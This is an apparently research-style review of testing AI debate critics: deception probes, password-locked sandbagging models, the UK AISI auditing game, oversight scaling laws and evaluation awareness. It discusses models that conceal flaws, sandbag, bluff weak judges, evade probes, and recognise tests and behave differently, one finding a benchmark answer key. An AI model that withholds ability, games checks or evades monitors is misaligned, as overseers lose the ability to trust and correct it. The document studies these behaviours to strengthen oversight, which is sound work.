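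The team trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between following Bob's errors and following the truth, and 75% on questions harder than any in its training set. The models evidently still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones. The probes worked best on the middle layers, and those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth.

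### When a probe learns the wrong thing

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can come to track a model's output rather than the correct answer. If the model is truthful in every training example, the correct answer and the answer the model should give have identical labels, so the examples can't determine which of the two the probe measures.

Jayabahu trained models on a game in which the prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. For one model that always lied to rivals, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so its rankings were almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. Someone using only the first probe might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth. However, the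 game is very simple, and the second probe may just have detected a copy of the value in the prompt.

Testers could make the same mistake by training a probe only on debates in which the critic exposed every flaw it noticed. They should add debates in which the critic concedes to a wrong answer or attacks a correct one. Ordinary debate training will produce many attacks on correct answers.

Narrow training data also cause probes to fail. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes failed on unfamiliar writing styles, and that training on varied styles raised their average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of instructions used to produce honest and deceptive examples explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. Matching probes to particular types of deception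 improved performance more than using one probe for all types. A developer might therefore train one probe for concealed data problems and another for misleading experiments.

Researchers have also used automatic labelling to look for features inside models that seem to represent deception. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), features labelled as deception did not prevent clear cases of strategic lying, so a convincing label is not enough for a safety case.

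### Probes on trained lies

In most of these tests, a prompt told the model to lie. The greater worry in debate is a critic that learned to conceal things during training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared the two situations. The researchers, at UK AISI, trained 13 models to have a hidden belief or habit and to deny it. One type of model believed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but when asked, it said it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning to confirm that the hidden belief was present.

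The table gives the median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Lies requested in a prompt | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, applied to the reply itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, applied when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
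| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A separate AI judge that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But the team had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which gave this judge an advantage. A critic that conceals flaws without mentioning it in its reasoning would be harder to catch.

Part of the drop came from the thresholds. The Apollo probe's AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but the threshold the team had set on ordinary chat no longer separated them well. Testers should therefore set thresholds on debate transcripts.

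Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the code earlier researchers used to set the Apollo probe's threshold. After correction, the probe caught 73.2% of lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with the original claim of at least 96%. Suppose a critic conceals a flaw in 10 of 1,000 debates. At the corrected rates, the probe would catch about 7 and raise about 10 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. The corrected figures come from lies that models were asked to tell, and the results on lies that models were trained to tell suggest that the probe would do worse on a critic that had learned to conceal flaws.

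None of these models was trained against the detectors. If a developer penalised the critic whenever a probe flagged it, the critic might learn to avoid being flagged while still concealing flaws.

### What counts as a lie

To measure a detector's accuracy, testers need examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have such examples. A model trained to give a false answer may do so by reflex, without trying to mislead anyone, and a model told to deceive may only be role-playing. The second problem is inherent in debate, because the rules assign the critic a side.

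Instructions can also change what a model believes. When the Google DeepMind researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. They didn't have this difficulty when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They concluded that the first instruction had probably changed the model's belief about itself.

A critic might sincerely judge a paper to be sound in a neutral conversation but flawed when its role is to attack it. Its private answer would then be honest but wouldn't show what it believed during the debate. Testers can check for this by telling the critic at the end of the debate that its role is over, then asking again with the transcript still in view.

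### Comparing all three

Combining the private answer, the probe and the debate gives eight patterns. In the table, "wrong" means the critic's reply or the probe's score indicates a flawed answer.

| Private answer | Probe | Critic in debate | Likeliest explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Raises the flaw | The critic is using what it knows |
| Wrong | Wrong | Doesn't raise it | Unused or withheld ability, or a judge it can't persuade |
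| Wrong | Sound | Raises the flaw | The probe missed it |
| Wrong | Sound | Doesn't raise it | A private guess, or a flaw that the probe missed |
| Sound | Wrong | Raises a flaw | The debate prompted a closer look, or the critic concealed its view in private |
| Sound | Wrong | Raises nothing | A false alarm, or concealment in both settings |
| Sound | Sound | Raises a flaw | A bluff, or a flaw it found only in debate |
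| Sound | Sound | Raises nothing | A sound answer, an honest miss, or concealment that the probe can't detect |

The second row is the easiest to act on, because testers can check the critic's private critique. The sixth is the hardest, because the critic denies the flaw everywhere and only the probe suggests there is one. A false alarm is often the likelier explanation. Testers can plant a similar flaw in other papers and see whether the pattern recurs. They can also ask an expert or another developer's model to look for a flaw in the original paper.

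When debate, direct questioning and the probe all indicate that an answer is sound, all three results may reflect the same error. If the model believes that a faulty statistical test is valid, it will call the test valid when asked directly and won't challenge it in debate, and the probe will find no sign that the model knows of the flaw. A model with a reason to hide a flaw from the judge also has a reason to hide it from testers, who could retrain the model.

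A mismatch between a critic's private answers and its debate arguments is therefore much stronger evidence than a match. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a critic is withholding flaws on some topic. Suppose also that a withholding critic's private answers would match its debate arguments 80% of the time, and those of a critic that isn't withholding would match 95% of the time. A match lowers the reviewer's estimate only to 17%, while a mismatch raises it to 50%.

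The difference is even larger for a weak probe. A probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.52 might catch 5% of lies and wrongly flag 1% of honest replies. If the estimate again starts at 20%, a clean result would lower it to 19%, while a flag would raise it to 56%.

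## Trying the tests on models built to underperform

The reviewer in the last example guessed that a withholding critic's private answers would match its debate arguments 80% of the time. Testers can replace that guess with a measurement by building critics that withhold an ability, running every test on them, and counting how many the tests catch. They need to do this because tests that never catch a withholding critic also give clean results.

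Researchers call a model with a deliberately built-in defect a model organism, after the animals that biologists use to study disease. It can serve as a known positive only if it has the ability it appears to lack. Otherwise, as *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge (2026)* points out, testers could spend their time trying to recover an ability the model no longer has.

### A silent critic and two controls

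For debate, testers need at least three kinds of critic. The silent critic can recognise one class of flaw, such as undisclosed comparisons, but doesn't mention it in debates. Its builders keep a password that makes it report these flaws, so they can prove it has the ability. The unskilled critic misses the same flaws because it can't recognise them. The ordinary critic, which is unaltered, recognises the flaws and reports them.

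The unskilled critic is the hardest to make, because training a model to lose a skill may only teach the model to hide it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had no reliable way to confirm that a model had lost an ability. One solution is to use a weaker model. Another is to invent a skill that no model has, such as reading a made-up code that marks discarded data in research logs. The builders teach the code to the silent and ordinary critics but not to the unskilled one. A newly taught skill may be easier to recover than one from the model's original training, so it would be sensible to try both.

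The critics should give different patterns of results:

| Test | Silent critic | Unskilled critic | Ordinary critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws of the chosen class | Misses most | Misses most | Catches most |
| Reward curve late in training | May be flat | May be flat | May be flat |
| Fine-tuning on a few good critiques | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain |
| Private question about the answer | May name the flaw | Can't name it | Names it, as in debate |
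| Probe for concealment | May flag the silence | Should flag nothing | Should flag nothing |

Planted flaws alone can't distinguish the first two critics. Telling them apart depends mostly on fine-tuning, and on private questions if the silent critic answers them honestly.

The people running the tests should not know which critics were built to underperform. They should set their thresholds in advance and give a probability that each critic is withholding before they learn the answer. They shouldn't have the password either. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* also keeps the password from the evaluator, since an evaluator who knew it wouldn't need any other method.

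Testers then record how many silent critics they caught, how many other critics they wrongly flagged, and how much ability they recovered. If S is the share of flaws a critic exposes, the last of these is

ability recovered = (S after − S before) / (S with password − S before).

Suppose the silent critic exposes 10% of the flaws at first, 58% after fine-tuning and 74% with the password. The testers have recovered 48 of the 64 missing percentage points, or 75%. But if the same fine-tuning raises the unskilled critic from 8% to 20%, about 12 of those 48 points may come from new learning. Subtracting them lowers the estimate to 56%.

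A handful of models can't establish a detection rate. If testers catch two silent critics out of two, the true rate could still be as low as 22% at 95% confidence. To show that it exceeds 90%, they would have to catch 29 out of 29, and those critics would have to differ enough to count as separate trials.

### What locked models give up

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models of about seven billion parameters to do a task well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

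In one of their tasks, the locked model had to explain the error in a program, which is close to a debate critic's job. GPT-4 created 3,726 usable examples by introducing errors into correct programs and explaining what was wrong with each. A critique counted as correct if an automatic similarity measure rated it close enough to GPT-4's explanation, so the scores are only a rough guide to whether the critiques were right.

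| What the testers had | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| Good worked examples | Nearly all of the hidden ability on programming and mathematics, often most of it from a single example; less on critiques |
| Examples from a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own level, but often far less than the hidden ability |
| No good examples, only a way to score answers | Most of the ability on programming and critiques, provided the locked model started at a high enough level |

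Critiques improved after a few examples but stayed well below the level the model reached with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is because the model was originally trained to write critiques with reinforcement learning, which worked better than imitating GPT-4's explanations. A developer who fine-tunes a debate critic on expert critiques could underestimate the critic's ability in the same way.

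The last row of the table is the most relevant to debate, where good examples are scarce. These experiments scored answers by reliably comparing them with the right ones. Reinforcement learning still did poorly on mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that almost never solved the problems, because training needed some early successes to build on.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) later tried several methods on locked models. Fine-tuning was generally the most effective, according to a summary by Jang and colleagues.

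The choice of examples also matters. Greenblatt and colleagues found that fine-tuning a locked model on one subject often unlocked it on every subject, but that this was not very effective if the model already did its best on the training subject. Training a critic on a thousand good critiques of arithmetic might therefore not help if it stays silent only about undisclosed comparisons. Testers who don't know what a critic might be withholding need examples of every type of flaw they care about.

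### The UK AISI auditing game

The researchers in these experiments knew which models they had locked. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, tested whether people who didn't know could identify such models. A red team built five models, two of which underperformed unless a password was present. A blue team had to work out which two, using the models, their scores on several standard tests and, for comparison, a weaker model that it knew to be harmless.

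The rules are a useful template for debate. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password than without it on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant on 100 questions. A harmless model could score at most 5 points below the model it was made from. The red team could give any model odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, so the blue team couldn't win just by noticing that someone had altered a model.

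The blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more to catch a sandbagger, and at 50% or less to clear a harmless model. After a trial round with simpler models, the final game had two phases, both with the same five models.

| Round | Methods available | Sandbaggers caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Reading transcripts, trying prompts | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
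| Final game, phase one | The same, plus probes | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final game, phase two | The same, plus training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

The blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. In phase one, the only model the team judged fit to deploy was a sandbagger.

One of the harmless models corresponded to the unskilled critic. It was a copy of the weak comparison model, padded to look much larger. The blue team expected a large model to do better and became 95% sure it was sandbagging. A reviewer with high expectations of a debate critic could make the same mistake.

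Training was the most useful method. The blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct answer to a question from the same test. This restored the full performance of the sandbagger that underperformed broadly, and the team caught it. The other sandbagger underperformed only on one set of computer-security tasks, and the team ran out of time to try training it on those. Taylor and colleagues later found that training on one example would have raised its score by about 35 points.

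That was nearly three times the 13 points that the password added, so a large gain doesn't show how much a model was withholding. Harmless models improved too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which the blue team took as a sign of sandbagging.

Removing underperformance was therefore easier than proving it existed. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on examples from the task itself, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. A debate developer could likewise fine-tune every critic on examples of each class of flaw, then measure how often it catches new examples. The safety case depends on the critic catching flaws, so the developer doesn't need to know why an earlier version missed them. But this works only for classes of flaw that the testers have thought of and can demonstrate.

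Probes did better than the blue team realised. They gave consistently high deception scores for the broad sandbagger in phase one, but they also responded to a harmless model's double negatives, and the team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. If the team had first run the probes on practice models that behaved similarly, it would have had a better idea of when the scores were reliable.

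The game had one blue team and ten models, counting the trial. Its tasks also had clear right answers, whereas debate critics would have to review open-ended research. The game is much better evidence that capable testers can fail than of how often they would.

### Telling the debaters to mislead

Kenton and colleagues tried a simpler built-in fault during debate training. They told the proposer to give wrong final answers. In some runs they also told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict by defending wrong answers and attacking right ones.

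At first the proposer obeyed the instruction, and sometimes wrote in its solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. Training then overrode the instruction, and by the end the proposer was solving problems normally. Its peak accuracy was similar to that in runs without the instruction.

By contrast, a critic told to mislead kept inventing arithmetic errors when the judge was weakened. The judge accepted these false claims, and training didn't correct the behavior. This made the judge's verdicts less accurate, but the proposer's accuracy still improved about as much as it did with a critic that wasn't told to mislead.

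A likely explanation is that the proposer lost reward by obeying the instruction, since wrong answers tend to lose debates. The critic often gained reward by obeying, since a false objection wins whenever the judge accepts it. If so, training removes a bad habit only to the extent that the judge penalises it. Critics without the instruction also learned to bluff the weakened judge, which supports this explanation.

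The proposer's recovery isn't specific to debate either. Training with the judge alone also overrode the instruction, though the judge's verdicts got worse sooner than in debate. An instruction in a prompt is also easier to remove than a habit that earlier training built into the weights. Kenton and colleagues call this "a relatively mild stress test" and leave trained misbehaviour to future work.

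Brown and colleagues tested a trained habit in the critic that deferred to false health claims. If we use an ordinary critic's final catch rate in place of the rate with a password, training with a perfect judge recovered about 80% of the missing ability, while training with weaker judges recovered less.

### Can a model sandbag on a task that people can check?

In these experiments, training usually recovered hidden ability when testers had a good example or a reliable score. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has proposed a general version of this finding, the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis. It covers models that aren't vastly more intelligent than people. Under the hypothesis, if such a model is capable of a task and people can check whether it has done it, existing training methods can nearly always get the model to do the task.

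For example, a critic might claim that a program crashes on a certain input, which anyone can check by running the program. If the critic can find such inputs, the hypothesis implies that training can make it report them.

The argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge, so training only has to bring it out, and a reliable check shows which attempts to reward. The main objection is that there may be no successful attempts to reward, if the model never produces one and people can't either. A weaker version of the hypothesis avoids this objection by covering only tasks that people can already do, so they can supply examples.

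A model that withholds also takes a risk, because it may not know which tasks people can demonstrate. But this risk would deter only a model that weighs such risks, and the deterrent depends on the model's uncertainty rather than on the strength of the training. The words "nearly always" in the hypothesis also allow for exceptions. Unless developers can identify these in advance, they can't use the hypothesis to rule out sandbagging on a particular task.

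Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, by Julian Stastny and Buck Shlegeris, accepts much of this for tasks where people have good examples. Fine-tuning a model on grandmasters' chess moves should bring it up to grandmaster level if it can imitate them. A model that still plays worse after this training was probably never that good, but one that plays equally well may have been much stronger all along. Similarly, if a critic learns to match experts who catch 60% of flaws, we can't tell from this whether it could have caught 90%.

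Stastny and Shlegeris are less optimistic about cases where a model has to learn from its own attempts, including debate. They expect it to be hardest to stop a model from holding back when it already knows which actions it wants to avoid, and much easier when it hasn't yet discovered the good ones. A critic that recognises a flaw and stays silent is therefore a harder case than one that could become a better debater with practice. They say they are highly uncertain overall.

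They suggest putting arguments written by people into debates between models, or having people use AI assistance to produce whole example debates. Redwood Research's notes on countermeasures name critics that withhold useful critiques as an important case, and recommend training these critics intensively on flaws that people have planted or already know about. Both suggestions turn part of the critic's job into a task that people can demonstrate.

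### Why debate is a hard case

If a critic points to a file of undisclosed comparisons, the judge can open the file and check, but if the critic reports no flaws, the judge can't tell whether there were any to find. The hypothesis therefore applies fairly well to answers with planted flaws, but much less well when the critic reports no flaws in an ordinary research paper.

A noisy judge makes the checkable half less reliable too. Suppose the judge accepts a real objection 60% of the time and a quibble 55% of the time. You would need about 1,500 debates of each kind to show reliably that the judge accepts real objections more often. If the rates were 90% and 10%, fewer than ten of each would be enough. A critic that mentions one kind of flaw in only one debate out of 10,000 would need 15 million debates to produce 1,500 examples. Reinforcement learning doesn't need statistical significance,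 but it has to learn from the same small difference in reward.

Some of Jang and colleagues' models kept withholding after reinforcement learning. In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues tested whether underperformance can also survive debate training. Both debaters were instructed to underperform on one topic. During training, their accuracy recovered more slowly on that topic than on others, and longer debates slowed the recovery further. The debaters underperformed badly enough that the judge often penalised them, but they kept doing so, mainly because improvement on other topics stopped carrying over to this one.

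The judge's strength made little difference in that second experiment, unlike in the first, so the evidence on weak judges is mixed. All of it comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions. Kenton and colleagues found that an extra turn helped their weakened judge, so a longer debate isn't always worse.

In a companion post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues argue that underperformance can survive training even if the model isn't strategically preserving it. Training may rarely include the relevant questions, the judge may not reward better behaviour, or the improvement may not spread to similar questions. Developers can check for each problem with a silent critic, because they know which questions should trigger its silence. If the catch rate doesn't recover, they can find out whether the cause is the mix of questions, the judge or the learning algorithm, and fix it before training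 the real debaters.

### From built models to natural ones

Developers are mainly worried about a critic whose underperformance arose without anyone designing it. A model built to underperform follows a rule that somebody chose, often as simple as whether a password is present. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that natural underperformance may depend on context in much more complicated ways. Their password-locked models had also just received training in the skill that the lock suppressed, which may have made that skill easier to elicit than it would be in a natural case.

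The way builders install a fault affects how hard it is to remove. In a toy experiment with very small networks, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked by fine-tuning. That is still a small number of examples, but a fault that developed over a long training run might be harder to remove than one added by a short fine-tuning run.

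Natural cases of underperformance could also be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform directly, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning. But it might also adapt when testers tried to draw out the ability it was hiding, which a password-locked model doesn't do.

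A test's failures on models built to underperform are more informative than its successes. If a test misses a silent critic that follows a simple rule, reviewers should give little weight to its clean result on a real critic. If the test catches it, the critic may just have been easy to catch. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* makes this point about password-locked models, which earlier researchers unlocked with prompts and further training. Testers should include some critics that resisted earlier attempts to unlock them, and report results for easy and hard critics separately.

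They can also look for natural examples, to check whether a test detects underperformance that nobody built into the model. Greenblatt and colleagues mention that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Few such cases are known, and this one may not have been deliberate.

A rough calculation shows how much the resemblance matters. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% chance that a critic is withholding, and the full set of tests wrongly clears 10% of the critics built to stay silent and correctly clears 80% of ordinary ones. If natural withholding looks like the built kind, a clean result lowers the chance of withholding to 3%. If there is a 50% chance that natural withholding looks so different that the tests clear it as often as they clear ordinary critics, a clean result lowers the chance of withholding only to 12%.

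Improving the tests until they missed just 1% of the built critics would lower that figure only to 11%. Once testers can catch most silent critics of one kind, they should spend their remaining effort building different kinds, preferably with teams that don't share methods.

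## Extending results from weaker models to stronger ones

Building silent critics and training exploiters can take months, and by the time testers finish, the developer may have a stronger model to deploy. Even without a new release, the deployed model keeps changing, because the safety case relies on continued training during deployment. In either case, the developer has to argue that the earlier results still hold.

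That argument often has to account for several changes at once. Suppose last year's critic caught 80% of the flaws planted in mathematics problems, with a model as the judge. To rely on that figure for this year's critic, which reviews research papers for human judges, the developer has to know how the catch rate changes with the debaters' strength, the kind of task and the judge. Evidence about the effect of one of these changes is little help in predicting the effects of the other two.

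### Early results with stronger debaters

The first trends come from models that are now several generations old. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. They made 20 debaters from four language models, partly by sampling many arguments and keeping the most persuasive. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate and the advantage of defending the right answer grew. When a single model argued for an assigned answer with no opponent, greater persuasiveness made the judge less accurate. Human judges' mistakes in debate most often came from a weak argument by the debater who was right, so a stronger argument from that debater would probably have helped.

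The trend was weaker on other tasks. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, mostly on tasks where the judge couldn't see the source text. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the advantage of defending the truth didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

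Both experiments used models that hadn't been trained to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to debate the story questions. Its win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. But the judge was almost as accurate when it read speeches from two models that never saw each other's arguments (75%, compared with 77% for debate). Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing evidence for both sides, whereas the critic in a safety case has to refute a particular answer.

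A newer result gives some reason to doubt that truth's advantage will keep growing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models persuaded people of true and false claims equally well when those people had little confidence in their initial answers. In one experiment, truth helped models less than it helped human persuaders, perhaps because the models were more persuasive overall. These were conversations rather than debates, and an opponent might have restored some of the advantage.

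### Ratings for attackers and overseers

The most direct attempt to turn such trends into forecasts is by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games between an attacker, which tries to get past oversight, and an overseer, which tries to stop it. Each model received one Elo rating for each role. If the attacker's rating is A and the overseer's is G, the overseer wins with probability

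p = 1/(1 + 10^((A − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives the overseer 91%.

They then related these ratings to general ability, which they measured by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' replies. They assumed that as general ability increases, skill in a game stays flat until a model can play at all, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows. The slope of the line is the number of points a model's game rating rises for each point of general ability. In a simple counting game with a known best strategy, the results followed this pattern.

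| Game | Attacker | Overseer | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | A player with a secret role | Five other players | Both improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The debaters | The judge | The judge improves, the debaters' rating stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A programmer hiding a fault | A code reviewer | Both improve, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
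| Wargames | An AI trying to escape from a company | The company's monitor | The monitor improves, the attacker's rating stays flat | 9.4% |

Debate looks best at 51.7%, but that is hardly reassuring because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other games, an overseer playing at random would almost never win.

The success rates in the table are for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and oversight has to succeed at every link. Suppose the overseer's and attacker's ratings both rise one for one with general ability, and an overseer 400 points below the attacker in general ability still wins half its games. Adding a model halfway between them gives each link a 76% chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is 58%. With two intermediate models, the overall chance falls to 56%, because the risk of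 failure at the additional link outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps between models.

The flat debater line is weaker evidence about competitiveness than it looks. A stronger model argues better for both the right answer and the wrong one, and these improvements can cancel out, as they can in self-play. The experiment tests how well judges cope with debaters and doesn't show whether either debater argues near its best.

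The forecasts also reach well beyond the data. General ratings in the experiments ran from 1103 to 1377, so a gap of 400 is wider than the gap between the weakest and strongest models. Engels and colleagues assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off and that the links in a chain succeed or fail independently. They told models to act as attackers but did not train them to do so. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset the judge's rating hardly rose with ability.

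### One extrapolation, with its uncertainty

Testers could adapt the method by treating the proposer as the attacker and the critic as the overseer. Suppose they have five models, spaced 50 points apart in general ability, and run 300 debates with each. In every debate, the proposer hides a flaw and a critic made from the same model tries to expose it. For each point of general ability, the critic's rating rises by 1 point and the proposer's by 1.5, so the critic's lead shrinks by half a point.

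A catch rate of d corresponds to a lead of 400 · log₁₀(d/(1 − d)). If the strongest of the five critics catches 80% of flaws, its lead is 241 points. On the fitted line, a model 100 points stronger would have a lead of 191 points and catch 75% of flaws, and a model 300 points stronger would have a lead of 91 points and catch 63%.

The table adds the standard 95% prediction interval for a straight line fitted to five points. This interval assumes that models deviate from the line only because of sampling error.

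| Model to predict | Predicted catch rate | Interval with 300 debates per model | Interval with 3,000 debates per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points stronger | 75% | 57% to 87% | 70% to 80% |
| 300 points stronger | 63% | 30% to 87% | 52% to 72% |

If the safety case needs a catch rate of 60%, as in the earlier example of the 12-hour research run, 300 debates per model are too few to support even the shorter extrapolation. With 3,000 per model, the developer could make a case for the next model but not for one 300 points ahead. The trend line falls below 60% after about 340 points, so a system could be unsafe even if the trend continues smoothly.

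These intervals don't account for the possibility that the trend stops being linear. They are also too narrow if models with the same general ability differ in how well they criticise, which is likely when developers train them differently.

### From checkable tasks to research papers

Results may not carry over from one task to another, even when both have an answer key. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that debate produced more accurate verdicts than the judge answering alone when the judge couldn't see the source text. On tasks without hidden text, debate had little or no advantage. A developer who had tested only reading comprehension would have overestimated how much debate helps in mathematics.

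Testers can measure this problem before they reach research papers by leaving out one kind of checkable task at a time, predicting its catch rate from the others, and recording the error. If the predictions for six kinds of task are typically wrong by 12 percentage points, the developer should allow for an error of at least that size on research papers. The error could easily be larger, because research papers, unlike the six kinds of task, have no answer key.

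It would also help to sort tasks by how long an expert needs to check them. Suppose a critic catches 85% of flaws that take ten minutes to confirm, 78% of those that take two hours and 70% of those that take three days. The developer then has reason to expect less than 70% on papers that would take weeks. If the catch rate barely changes across that range, extrapolating to longer tasks is safer, at least for a critic that isn't withholding flaws it has found.

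### From model judges to human judges

Most experiments on debate use model judges because they are cheap and fast. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, compared model judges with human ones. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each human participant in the debate test judged one debate. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic.

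| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's loss, but the other changes were not. When the researchers gave the models true or false beliefs in advance, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did gain significantly, so the results for model judges are mixed.

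People gained the most but were still far less accurate than most of the models, probably because, as the researchers also suggest, the models already knew many of the facts that people learned from the debate. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, where neither kind of judge could know the story, people reached 88% accuracy and models 76%. Human judges may therefore do better or worse than model judges depending on what each knows beforehand, so a developer can't use a fixed correction to convert one result into the other.

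People's accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than guessing. Combining several people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. Panels of models showed no significant gain from the debate, and larger panels didn't help, perhaps because copies of one model make the same mistakes. None of the debaters had trained against these judges, so the study doesn't show how well people would resist a debater that had learned their weaknesses.

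Changing the judge also changes which strategies work best. A critic may be near its best before a model judge but could win far more often before a human judge by critiquing differently. Suppose the two judges would disagree on at most a fraction q of debates, whichever policies the debaters used. If neither debater could gain more than δ by changing its policy before the model judge, neither could gain more than δ + 2q before the human judge. With δ = 0.01 and q = 0.05, the limit rises from 0.01 to 0.11. With a margin of 0.5, the earlier formula then allows the proposer to lie on up to 22% of questions instead of 2%.

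Measuring q on ordinary debates will probably underestimate it, because a debater in training can seek out the cases where people and models disagree. Testers therefore need people to score some exploiter runs, even if only a few. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters had similar architectures and training, and that people overseeing superhuman AI might face quite different failures.

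The judge may also fall behind as the debaters improve. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) kept the same pair of models and varied the judge. With the weakest judge, a protocol in which the models worked through their disagreement together did 6.3% better than debate, but with two stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it suggests that a judge needs a certain level of skill to benefit from debate.

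### Why trends might continue, and why they might break

The main reason to expect smooth trends is that debaters' abilities usually improve gradually. Finding a flaw in a paper, for example, takes reading, statistics, programming and persistence, which seldom all improve suddenly in one model. In the games that Engels and colleagues ran, ratings mostly rose gradually or stayed flat. Successive models from one developer also tend to share much of their training, so the last model is a reasonable guide to the next.

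A model's willingness to use an ability is harder to extrapolate than the ability itself. Several generations of critic models might be able to recognise tests before one acts on that ability, and until then testers who track only the critics' catch rate would see nothing unusual.

In open models, the ability to recognise tests grows slowly with size. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) measured how well models tell test transcripts from real ones and found that AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. The strongest model reached 0.71, below a human score of 0.82. But training a model to follow instructions raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, and the larger gain is more than a hundredfold increase in size would add at that rate. A developer who changes its training method could therefore produce a model that departs from a trend based on size.

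Frontier models appear to be better at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier study of nine of them, in which AUROC reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The model could have recognised the test more often than that, since it can do so without mentioning it. The same paper describes a model that guessed which benchmark it was taking and found the answer key. In OpenAI's work on reducing scheming, training reduced covert misbehaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

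If a critic performs well only when it recognises that it is being tested, its catch rate in tests might follow the predicted trend exactly while its catch rate in deployment falls.

Underperforming selectively takes skill, because a model has to know the right answer and avoid it without looking broken. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to do badly on multiple-choice tests tended to favour particular answer positions rather than avoid the right answers. The paper cites earlier work in which frontier models could underperform selectively when told to, and some models did so without being told. This ability seems more likely to appear somewhere between small and large models than to be present at every size.

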